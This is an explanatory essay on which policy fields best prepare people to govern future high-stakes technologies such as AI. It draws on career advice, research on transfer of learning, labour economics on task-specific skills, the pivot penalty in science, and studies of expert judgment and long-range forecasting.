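# Which policy fields teach skills that carry over to governing high-stakes technologies

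## The career question and the four fields

People who take a first policy job to help govern dangerous technologies have to pick a field before knowing which technology will need attention. A working life lasts about forty years, and the technology that most needs sound rules in the 2050s may exist today only as laboratory research, or not at all, so nobody is hiring staff to regulate it. The available jobs are in fields that grew up around earlier problems, such as nuclear weapons, computer break-ins and climate change, or around the technologies that governments are trying to catch up with now, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology. A field's value as training therefore depends on how much of what it teaches stays useful once the problem changes.

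A high-stakes technology is one whose misuse, accidents or contested control could do harm on a national or global scale. Governance is the work of steering how people build and use such a technology. 80,000 Hours, in *Working in US AI policy* (2019), counts shared norms, best practice and private contracts as policy alongside legislation. In this sense, governance includes both an inspection agreement between two states and a contract in which a company accepts outside testing of its product. The source field is the policy field in which a person trains, and the target problem is the later governance problem on which they hope to use that training.

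Career capital means the skills, knowledge, contacts and credentials that let a person do more useful work later. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation for people who want to do a lot of good with their work, made the term popular. In *Our new series on building skills*, it also includes character and savings.

### Advice on preparing for later problems

The career question appeared in roughly this form in 2020, when Koehler (2020) posted a list of careers, *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths*, to an online forum in June. 80,000 Hours published a version on its own site in August as *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020). For the list, 80,000 Hours asked six advisers which paths they thought people undervalued, and it leaned towards including any path that came up twice. One entry covered policy careers outside AI and pandemic risk, which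 80,000 Hours already recommended. 80,000 Hours admitted that it did not know what such careers should ultimately aim to achieve. It suggested working in an area that is plausibly important for the long-term future, building knowledge and career capital there, and deciding later which policies to pursue. Its examples included reducing extreme climate risks, promoting international cooperation and protecting political systems from a slide into authoritarian rule.

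This suggestion works only if what a person learns in the first area helps in the next, and the entry gives no evidence that it does. 80,000 Hours repeats the advice nearly word for word on its current page, *Policy careers focused on other pressing global issues*, where it calls the career "under-researched" and describes its own review as "based on a shallow investigation". The advice may well be right, but it is not a research finding.

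80,000 Hours gives much fuller advice to people who want to work on AI in the United States. Its guide *The US AI policy landscape*, first published in November 2025, tells people early in a policy career to "avoid tunnel vision on AI policy roles". An intern in Congress will not specialise in AI risk and will probably spend much of the day answering phones, but may still gain contacts, a credential and a sense of how legislation progresses. The guide suggests that people judge a job by whom they would meet, what they would learn about policymaking and the subject, which skills they would practise and get feedback on, and how strong a credential it provides. *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, a February 2026 newsletter piece from 80,000 Hours, makes the same point, advising people to build career capital before they specialise. It also suggests getting experience with policy tools that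 matter for AI, such as research funding or export controls, which a junior official can learn in an office that does not work on AI.

Some parts of career capital transfer between jobs more easily than others. 80,000 Hours notes that skills from a state government job carry over to Washington, while the contacts and local knowledge may be worth little outside the state. A security clearance, which is government permission to see secret material, makes its holder more competitive for other jobs that require one. Other credentials are valued more in one policy community than in another. A field can therefore be good for making contacts but poor for learning transferable skills, or the reverse, and a single rating of its career capital would hide that difference.

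The advice to learn broadly first is in tension with how policy often changes, in short bursts after a crisis or a discovery. 80,000 Hours warns that a person who switches to an issue only after the burst begins may arrive too late. Its example is COVID-19, which turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight. They had stayed with one subject for years while few others cared about it, rather than keeping their options open. 80,000 Hours resolves the tension by recommending broad learning first and a targeted role afterwards, with a shorter broad phase for people who expect the decisive choices on AI within three to five years.

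Other guidance favours subject knowledge. 80,000 Hours' career review *AI policy in the US government* says that jobs which show command of the technology are often worth more than a generic policy background. It generally advises against a low-level civil service post as a first step towards influence on AI, because promotion takes a long time. *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* recommends general career capital for most students but says that specialising early, though riskier, can give an advantage in a niche. According to the EA Forum's *Career capital* entry, 80,000 Hours once recommended flexible career capital to people unsure of their path and later gave it less emphasis. All of this is advisers' considered opinion, much of it from one organisation, and none of them followed two groups through their careers to see which ended up more useful.

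### What the four fields are

**Nuclear security**, in the broad sense, covers nuclear weapons, the material that could be used to make them and the agreements that limit both. In the United States, the Department of Defense makes most of the key policy decisions on the weapons, according to 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons safety and security*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, manages the stockpile. The State Department, Congress, think tanks and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, also employ specialists. An official in Washington mostly reads, drafts and attends meetings. An inspector's day in the field starts with the facility's accounts of its nuclear material, according to Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei's *A Day in the Life of a Nuclear Safeguards Inspector*. The inspector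 then spends four to six hours on site, carrying up to 15 kilograms of equipment, and checks cameras and seals or counts spent fuel in a pond. Back at headquarters, inspectors review surveillance data and help to evaluate whole countries. Inspection is seldom a first job, since the IAEA's vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) asked for at least five years' relevant experience.

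**Cybersecurity** protects computer systems, and the data and machinery that depend on them, from theft, tampering and sabotage. Cybersecurity policy sets rules such as who must report a break-in, what standards software must meet before a government buys it, and how the owners of power grids must defend them. Large technology companies, banks, hospitals and governments all employ security staff. 80,000 Hours observed in 2020 that private firms usually pay more, while a public post may be the better route to a high-level clearance and classified projects. Security analysts spend their weeks sorting real attacks from false alarms, getting colleagues to repair known faults, and trying to get past their own organisation's defences to test them. After a successful attack, they stop all other work to find out what happened. Officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are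 less directly involved in this work. They assess, for instance, how AI might open new weaknesses in electricity and communications networks.

**Climate coordination** covers greenhouse gas emissions and the money and rules that countries use to cut them or to cope with the warming. The main international agreements are the United Nations climate convention of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each country sets its own target and reports on its progress. People in the field work for environment, energy, finance and foreign ministries, the convention's secretariat in Bonn, development banks, research institutes and campaign groups. National officials spend most of the year checking emissions figures, drafting positions and getting other ministries to agree to them, which can be harder than getting other countries to agree. At the annual United Nations conference, they may spend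 two weeks going through draft text clause by clause with delegates from nearly 200 governments.

**Emerging-technology policy** governs technologies whose uses and dangers are still unsettled, currently AI above all, but also advanced chips, biotechnology and quantum computing. It overlaps with biosecurity, the prevention of natural and engineered pandemics. US employers include the Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides which advanced technologies companies may sell abroad, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Congressional committees, state governments, think tanks and technology companies also hire. In *A career in technology policy*, Parsons (2026) says technology policy advisers start from a given technology and keep asking how it affects an issue, whereas other policy analysts may consider the technology later. The work is mostly reading and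 writing. *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?* (2025), from TechCongress, a fellowship programme that brings technologists into Congress, describes advisers turning a steady flow of reports, hearings and academic studies into analysis. Congressional staff do this while covering several other subjects, and work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session.

These fields overlap. *Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026), a Stimson Center study of the US nuclear security workforce, drew on 17 interviews and a roundtable of 12 practitioners. Participants expected the new generation of small, highly automated reactors to make cybersecurity an unavoidable requirement of nuclear work, and they reported that suitable specialists were already scarce and expensive. Someone who trains in cybersecurity could therefore end up protecting a reactor without planning to change fields. People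 also change fields in mid-career. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow whom the Council on Foreign Relations interviewed for *How I Got My Career in Foreign Policy* (2025), started out in the media industry.

### Three questions that career advice runs together

A person may ask which field best prepares someone for a known problem, or which is best for a problem that nobody can yet describe. A government or charitable funder instead asks which mix of people to train. Advice on one of these questions does not automatically apply to the others.

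Deep knowledge of one field is clearly useful when the problem is already known. In 1981 Franklin Miller and Gil Klinger, two young officials in the US Defense Department, compared the official guidance on nuclear targeting with the actual war plans and found the plans far less restrained. Seven years later, in a more senior post, Miller reviewed the targeting again and concluded that the country could halve the number of strategic weapons it believed it needed. 80,000 Hours thinks this work probably contributed substantially to the cuts of the 1990s. Although this is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, it is hard to see how a newcomer could have done the work. However, 80,000 Hours also notes that people who reach senior posts in the Defense Department tend to build broad national security credentials before they specialise in nuclear matters.

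The 2025 advice on AI also concerns a known problem. Its reader already wants to work on AI and is unsure only which office or policy tool will matter, so working on something else for a while is an indirect way to reach a problem they have already chosen. This is a weaker claim than the one in the 2020 list, where the eventual problem is unknown, so evidence for the AI advice would not be enough to support the older suggestion.

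The answers can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose two future problems are equally likely, a treaty that needs inspectors and a wave of software theft, and usefulness is scored from 0 to 10.

| Training | Treaty problem | Software problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| General policy work | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who knows that the treaty is coming should train in nuclear security. Someone who does not know should choose general policy work, which has the higher average. Suppose a government can train two people. If it needs one excellent adviser when the problem arrives, it should train one nuclear specialist and one cybersecurity specialist, because one of them will score 8 whichever problem it is, while two generalists would each score 5. If the two people's contributions add up, two generalists are better, with a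 total of 10 against 8. The right mix depends on whether the problem calls for the best single expert or for several competent people, which the person choosing a first job cannot control and may never learn. If a nuclear specialist scored 3 instead of 0 on the software problem, nuclear training would average 5.5 and beat general policy work even for someone who does not know which problem is coming.

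Real workforce planners also have to work with the staff they already have. McAllister counts about 62,000 workers in the NNSA, its laboratories and its sites, of whom about 2,000 are federal employees and the rest contractors. Around 18% of the workforce could retire now, and more than half have spent less than five years at their location. McAllister recommends hiring people from broad educational backgrounds who want to keep learning, and making it easier for people with transferable skills to move in from other fields. That is sensible for an employer short of experienced staff, since one good recruit from elsewhere fills a gap. But it doesn't follow that a graduate should train in another field first, because an employer's willingness to hire some outsiders doesn't show whether the extra years would be worthwhile for any one person.

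## How far skills carry over from one kind of work to another

Training in one field to work later in another depends on transfer, which means using what a person learned in one setting in a different one. Psychologists call it near transfer when the settings are similar and far transfer when they are not. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) gives everyday examples of near transfer: someone who knows one make of smartphone can soon use another, and someone who can cook spaghetti bolognese has a head start on chicken pasta. Learning Latin to reason better in mathematics would require far transfer. Gobet and Sala (2022) accept in *Cognitive Training* that some cases are ambiguous, and a change of policy field is often one of them. An inspector who moves from reactors to data centres still visits sites and checks records, but has to learn a new technology from the beginning.

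In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued that practice at one activity improves another only to the extent that the two share elements. In one experiment they had people guess the areas of rectangles, telling them the true area after each guess, until they guessed well. They also tested the same people on other shapes before and after the practice. With one exception, people improved more on shapes like the ones they had practised than on different ones. Thorndike and Woodworth could identify what carried over. People remembered how big a certain rectangle looked and compared a triangle with it, and one person had learned to correct for guessing too low. They concluded that words such as "attention" and "accuracy" each cover many separate abilities.

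These small experiments tested simple judgments, which are very different from the work of a ministry. The rule is still useful for thinking about policy careers because it replaces a vague question, such as whether nuclear policy is good preparation for AI policy, with the more specific question of which parts of the two jobs are the same. "Analytical skills" in a job advertisement may mean reading treaty text in one office and reading computer logs in another.

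### Noticing that old knowledge applies

People can fail to notice that two problems have the same solution. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this with a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Gick and Holyoak gave the puzzle on its own to 50 students, and four (8%) found the answer.

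Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead to it from every side, but they are mined to explode under a large force. The general sends small groups down different roads so that they all arrive at once. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the ray. When the experimenters told students to use the story as a hint, 76% proposed the converging rays, at least in outline.

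In a later experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, one of them about the fortress, for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried the tumour puzzle. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, and 11 (92%) solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, three (20%) solved it, but two of those three gave only a partial answer and said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups recalled the fortress story equally well, so forgetting does not explain the gap. When people memorised only the fortress story, about 40% solved the puzzle without a hint, and a hint raised the total to 76%.

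*The Use of Diagrams in Analogical Problem Solving* (Pedone, Hummel and Holyoak, 2001) sums up these experiments and a second set from 1983. About 10% of people solve the tumour puzzle with no story, 30% after reading the story, and 80% once they also hear that the story is relevant. Holyoak took part in all of this work, so the summary is not an independent check. Pedone and colleagues repeated one of the 1983 experiments using diagrams of converging arrows instead of a story. The diagrams did not help until the students got a hint, after which more than 60% succeeded. When the arrows moved on the screen, 55% found the answer without any hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) had people read two stories with the same solution, and how much they transferred to the puzzle depended on how well they could say what the stories had in common. An official who has seen inspection work in two different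 treaties, and can state the principle behind both, may therefore be better placed to apply it elsewhere than one who knows a single treaty in great detail.

Old knowledge can also suggest a wrong answer. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students worked out their own plans for capturing the fortress before they saw the tumour puzzle. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 later suggested spreading the ray treatments over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. This idea fails because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The students were told to write down anything that came to mind, so some may not have believed in it. Students who got the fortress story with its solution also came up with fewer alternatives, an average of 1.17 each against 2.12 for those without a story. A strong precedent can thus narrow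 the search for solutions, which can help or harm depending on whether the precedent fits.

The comparison with policy work has limits. Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising from one puzzle and a few stories, which they had written to match it, whereas officials can't be sure that an earlier case matches the present one. But officials often get hints. A ministry that hires an arms-control specialist to work on an AI agreement has already told that person that the old knowledge is relevant, and colleagues will keep asking how arms control dealt with the same difficulty. Failing to notice that earlier knowledge applies is likely to matter more when the problem is so new that nobody has thought of whom to ask.

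### Whether demanding work sharpens the mind

Sala and Gobet found that chess players score half a standard deviation above other people on tests of mental ability, which puts the average player ahead of about 69% of non-players. Some people expect years of difficult work in any field to make a person better at thinking about the next one, and chess and music seem to support them. But clever people may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it. Finding out whether chess makes people cleverer requires an experiment in which some children learn chess and others do not.

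Sala and Gobet combined the results of such experiments in three meta-analyses, covering chess lessons, music lessons and exercises for working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. In the initial estimates, trained children did better than untrained ones on school subjects and mental tests by 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory.

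Most of the gain disappeared when the comparison was fairer. In many of the studies, the control group was passive, meaning that the untrained children did nothing special. The trained children had a new activity and perhaps expected to do well, and either could raise their scores. An active control group gets a different new activity, so both groups have the same excitement. Against passive groups, music lessons gave a gain of 0.25 standard deviations and working-memory exercises 0.18. Against active groups, the gains fell to 0.03 and 0.05, too small to tell apart from zero. Only one chess study had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10. Near transfer held up much better, as children who did working-memory exercises improved on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations with either kind of control group.

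Gobet and Sala later pooled 14 meta-analyses with almost 22,000 participants, including adults and older people, and added video games to the list of activities. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before any correction and 0.00 once they kept only active control groups and allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They found no sign that one kind of training worked better than another, since chance alone could account for the differences. Sala and Gobet recommend that schools and professional courses teach the material of a subject rather than general problem-solving.

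Someone who spends ten years negotiating agreements learns specific skills, such as how to find wording that two hostile delegations will accept, and some of these are useful in any negotiation. The meta-analyses provide little evidence about such skills, because the programmes were mostly short, many of the participants were children, and the tests measured general abilities. They are strong evidence, however, against recommending a field on the grounds that it is difficult and prestigious and must therefore train good minds. If former nuclear officials do well in AI policy, the reason may be, as with the chess players, that the field attracted able people in the first place.

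### Skill that belongs to tasks

Some skills are broader than the knowledge of a single job but narrower than general intelligence, and many jobs use them in different amounts. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, built an economic model of these skills, which they call task-specific human capital, meaning skills that keep their value in any job made up of similar tasks. In their example, a carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker keeps more of this capital than one who becomes a baker.

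The model starts with two tasks, analytical and manual. Each job has a weight between 0 and 1 on analytical work, and the rest is on manual work. If the weight on analytical work is *a* in the old job and *b* in the new one, the task distance between the jobs is |*a* − *b*|, and a worker who moves keeps the fraction 1 − |*a* − *b*| of the task-specific skill. For example, the distance between a job with a weight of 0.75 and one with a weight of 0.5 is 0.25, so a worker who moves between them keeps 75% of that skill. A worker who moves from purely analytical to purely manual work keeps none of it.

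Gathmann and Schönberg add up the task-specific skill a worker brings from every earlier job, discounting each job by its distance from the current one. After a year in one job and a year in another at a distance of 0.5, a worker has 1.5 years' worth of task-specific skill in the second job. The model also includes general experience, which keeps its full value in any job, and occupation-specific skill, which loses all its value when the worker leaves the occupation.

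Real jobs have more than two tasks. Gathmann and Schönberg took theirs from a German survey that asked about 30,000 employees, in each of four rounds, which of 19 tasks they did at work, from repairing to teaching. Each occupation then becomes a list of 19 numbers, the share of its workers who do each task. To compare two lists *x* and *y*, they used

distance = 1 − (Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ) / (√Σ*x*ᵢ² × √Σ*y*ᵢ²)

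The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 when the jobs involve the same tasks in the same proportions and 0 when they share no tasks, so the distance runs from 0 to 1. Papermakers and printers were only 0.002 apart. The longest move in the data was between banking and unskilled construction work.

Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with social security records of more than 100,000 German workers between 1975 and 2001. People who changed occupation moved to similar work much more often than if they had moved at random. The moves also became shorter as people gained experience, especially among university graduates. Accumulated skill raised graduates' wages by about 36% over their first ten years of work. Gathmann and Schönberg attributed 40% of this growth to task-specific skill, 46% to general experience and 14% to the particular occupation.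 In the article that followed, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) attributed up to 52% of wage growth to task-specific skill.

People who choose to move may do so because they have found an unusually good job, which would hide the wage loss from moving. Gathmann and Schönberg therefore also looked at workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed. From these workers' wages they calculated that a graduate with ten years in an occupation would lose 12.3% after moving to similar work and 30.1% after moving to very different work. The second loss is about two and a half times the first, which the introduction to the 2008 draft rounds up to "almost three times". Each year in an occupation adds about 1% to wages through occupation-specific skill and 2.3% through task-specific skill. After ten years, a graduate who changes occupation loses all of the 10% from occupation-specific skill. The 23% from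 task-specific skill is lost in proportion to how different the new work is, about a tenth of it in the move to similar work and nearly nine-tenths in the move to very different work.

Wages are a reasonable measure of skill where firms compete for workers, but a poor one in government, where pay follows grade and length of service. Gathmann and Schönberg also restricted their analysis to men who had worked only in West Germany, and their records left out civil servants, so evidence on government officials has to come from other studies. Their method carries over best, since anybody can list the tasks in two policy jobs and see how far they overlap.

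### An illustrative comparison of two careers

An example makes the method easier to follow. Suppose that policy jobs consist of four tasks, and that an arms-control official and a cybersecurity responder, who deals with computer break-ins, are both considering a move into AI governance. One possible job is inspecting data centres under an AI treaty, and the other is handling accidents and attacks involving AI systems. The weights below are invented for illustration.

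| Job | Negotiating | Technical inspection | Drafting rules | Responding to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-control official | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cyber responder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| AI treaty inspector | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| AI incident officer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For the official and the inspector, multiplying the weights task by task and adding gives 0.12 + 0.20 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.34. The squares of the weights in each row add up to 0.36, so each square root is 0.6 and the bottom of the fraction is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The cosine is 0.34 / 0.36, or 0.94, and the distance is 1 − 0.94 = 0.06. The same steps give the other distances.

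| Distance from | to AI treaty inspector | to AI incident officer |
|---|---|---|
| Arms-control official | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Cyber responder | 0.28 | 0.06 |

The official is close to the AI inspection job, and the responder is close to the AI incident officer's job. The official would find it much harder to move into incident work than the responder would to move into inspection, because incident work makes up half of the incident officer's job and none of the official's. If both AI jobs are equally likely to need people, the responder has the shorter average distance to them, 0.17 against 0.28. The official's average is shorter only if there is more than a two-thirds chance that the inspection job is the one that needs people.

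These distances are better for ranking moves than for estimating how much skill a person would keep, because the two-task model and the cosine formula give different amounts. A move from 0.75 to 0.5 has a distance of 0.25 in the model but only 0.11 under the cosine formula. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights is a simple measure that works for four tasks and agrees with the two-task model. On that measure, the official is 0.2 from the inspector's job and 0.5 from the incident officer's, while the responder is 0.4 from the inspector's and 0.2 from the incident officer's. The order of the moves stays the same, but the short moves are considerably longer than under the cosine formula.

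A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as one task. "Technical inspection" in the table covers both counting spent fuel and checking what a cluster of computer chips has been used for. These could be treated as two tasks, with the official knowing only the nuclear one and the cyber responder and the AI inspector both doing the computer one. The official's distance from the inspector's job would then rise from 0.06 to 0.61, while the responder's would stay at 0.28. The cyber responder would become the better candidate for the treaty job, even though neither person's skills had changed.

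The truth is probably between these two cases. Let *s* be the share of nuclear inspection skill that is also useful for inspecting computers. The official's distance from the inspector's job is then 1 − (0.14 + 0.2*s*) / 0.36, which is less than 0.28 only if *s* is above about 0.6. In this example, arms control is therefore better preparation for AI inspection than cybersecurity only if more than about 60% of nuclear inspection skill carries over to computers. Nobody has measured that share, but Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments give a reason to suspect that it is smaller than people with the skill believe.

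### What happens when researchers change subject

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) uses the same formula to measure how far scientists move from their earlier work. The study compares the journals a paper cites with the journals cited in the author's papers from the previous three years. A distance of 0 means the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 means no journals in common. The study counts a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% of papers from the same field and year, so the average hit rate is 5% in every field.

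Among 25.8 million papers, 7.4% of those that moved least from their authors' earlier work were hits, against 2.2% of those that moved furthest. Hill and colleagues call this loss of impact the pivot penalty. It also appears in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades. Among about 800,000 patents with an estimated market value, inventors who had moved further produced less valuable ones. The estimates come from how the owner's share price changed on the day the patent was issued, so they do not depend on which scientists cite one another.

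Researchers whose work is going badly may be more likely to change subjects, so low impact could be a cause of the move and not a result. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that forced people to move or drew them away. One was the retraction of a paper, in which a journal formally withdraws it. Scientists who had been building on the paper lost part of the basis for their work through no choice of their own. Compared with similar scientists unaffected by a retraction, they moved further from their earlier work and the impact of their papers fell.

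The COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, drew researchers in. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers on the disease from 2020. Some of the researchers had worked on related viruses, and others on something quite different. COVID-19 papers attracted a great many citations, but the same pattern held among them: the further researchers had moved from their earlier work, the less often they produced a hit. This is probably the closest case in this literature to preparing for an unknown problem, because a new danger appeared within weeks and thousands of capable people turned to it.

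The penalty for newcomers appeared among junior and senior researchers, among the more and the less productive, in teams that brought in new collaborators, and among people with research grants. The result about collaborators is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make up for a lack of background by working with people who have it. Such teams may still be worthwhile, because the penalty is an average across papers, and outsiders sometimes bring a method that a whole field later adopts.

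The size of the pivot penalty is uncertain. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviews the research under its earlier title, an anonymous referee praises the data but says the benefits of pivoting need more attention. The referee also suggests that changes in journals' preferences or the timing of rewards might explain part of the result, and questions using journals to stand in for fields. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Hill and colleagues repeat the calculation with 154 broad fields instead of about 40,000 journals. The moves then look much smaller, with only 5% of papers above a distance of 0.5, but a penalty remains. Broader job categories have the same effect, since merging two kinds of inspection into one task makes people look closer to a new job than they may be.

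*Become a better you* (2021) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares scientists' later papers with their own early ones, and finds that those who had changed direction more were more likely to see their citations rise. One possible reason is that scientists move into "hot" fields where the average paper gets more citations, although the correlation held in all the cases the study examined. The results may also differ because they cover different periods. Hill and colleagues compare a scientist's paper with their work from the previous three years, so they measure the effect soon after a move, while comparing early with late work gives people time to learn the new subject. If that is the explanation, part of the penalty lasts only for the first few years, and someone who changes field well before the new problem becomes urgent could avoid much of it, but neither study settles this.

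Citations are an odd measure of policy work. Scientists who change fields lose citations partly because their new colleagues don't know them and their old ones stop reading their papers. Officials who change fields also lose contacts and reputation, but outsiders can't see much of their best work, such as keeping a clause out of a regulation. Scientific papers also have to contain something new, while much policy work consists of applying known procedures competently, which may be easier to do in a second field.

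Most of the researchers in the *Nature* study had already built up a body of work, unlike a person choosing a first job. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) covers an earlier stage, with data on all 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 38.5% were outside the field of the applicant's previous degree. Applicants who made an average-sized change were 5.3% less likely to be admitted than comparable applicants who stayed in their field, a drop of 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%. That is about the same as the effect of an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

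Admitted students who had changed field also took longer to finish. At any given time, their rate of graduating was 10.7% lower than that of students who had not changed. Xiang and colleagues found no difference in how many papers the two groups published or how often other researchers cited them, and no sign that students who had changed field were more likely to produce exceptional work. The disadvantages are fairly modest. The lower admission rate may reflect the caution of committees more than any lack of skill, but the slower progress suggests that these students had something to catch up on. The finding on publications is harder to interpret because it covers only students whom a committee judged strong enough to admit.

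A recommendation from someone in the new field may help an applicant. The admission penalty was about three-quarters smaller for people recommended by a researcher who published in the field they were applying to. Chance could explain this result on the main measure of distance, but not on the two alternative measures. A recommendation is partly evidence of skill, because the writer has usually taught the applicant or worked on a project with them. For an arms-control official who wants to move into AI governance, the equivalent might be writing a report with AI specialists or spending a year on secondment to their office. Either would teach some of the missing subject and give the next employer someone to ask about the official.

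## When experience produces good judgment

Transfer is useful only if people have learned something worth carrying over. Ten years in a field usually teaches people its facts and procedures, but may not make them better at judging what will happen or which option will work. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments in which national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partner countries estimated how likely statements about current and future events were to be true. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

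Friedman found that officials had the same biases as the general public, even though officials have strong reasons to be accurate. Two minutes of training significantly improved their answers, so years on the job had apparently not taught them something that is easy to start learning.

### Regular cues and quick feedback

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to explain why some professionals have excellent intuition and others do not. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often recognise the right course of action at once, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. They had expected to disagree, but they agreed that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular, meaning that observable signs are reliably linked to what happens next. People must also have enough practice to learn those signs,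 with quick and clear feedback on whether their judgments were right.

Fire commanders meet both conditions, because a burning building usually shows signs before it collapses and a commander sees many fires. Nurses who care for very sick newborns meet them too. Some could tell that a baby had a serious infection before the blood tests showed it. Researchers who questioned them closely found that they relied on a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature. Traders who pick individual shares do not meet the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price, so even thirty years of practice would teach a trader very little.

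A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they play enough of them to learn which bets pay off over time. A diplomat may take part in only five major negotiations in a career, which is too few to tell a good approach from a lucky one.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Similarly, a foreign policy official convinced that a rival state is hostile may persuade the government to build up its forces, and then take the rival's build-up in response as proof of having been right.

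People can't judge from their own confidence whether they have real skill. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the pieces of information fit together, even when the information is poor.

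One person can be skilled at some tasks in a job and unskilled at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and regard it as normal. Auditors may be good at checking hard figures, such as the money customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rainfall better than hail. Intelligence analysts may know a conflict well and get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success with the short-term judgments can then make them too confident in the long-term ones.

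More years of the same work may not help either. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) point out that people stop improving when their practice no longer challenges them, as a tennis player would after thousands of hours against beginners. An official who has written the same kind of briefing for fifteen years may be in a similar position. It is therefore more useful to ask which tasks a person has practised and how they found out about their mistakes than how long they have worked in a field.

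### Forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years

Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting was impossible because history depends on too many accidents. They asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their evidence was an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts were no better than newspaper readers at forecasting political events years ahead. Newer results from the same project are more encouraging about one subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, revisited forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that they could not fully check until 2022.

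Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups, such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change or regions break away in 40 cases, including Ukraine and Russia, Sudan, and Canada. The researchers counted people as specialists on the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries if they said they had worked on the subject for much of their career or, in 1997, had written about it. Four people qualified in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Nine of the 1997 group counted as specialists on borders. The others were well-educated generalists or experts on something else.

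Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers also compared people with a rule that gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries that changed in that period. This rule has an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known that share in advance.

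| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear: simple rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: simple rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Specialists forecast nuclear proliferation better than non-specialists, but not border changes. Over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%, so the specialists' advantage did not come from predicting proliferation everywhere. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Everyone became less accurate as the forecasts reached further ahead, but the error grew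 about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

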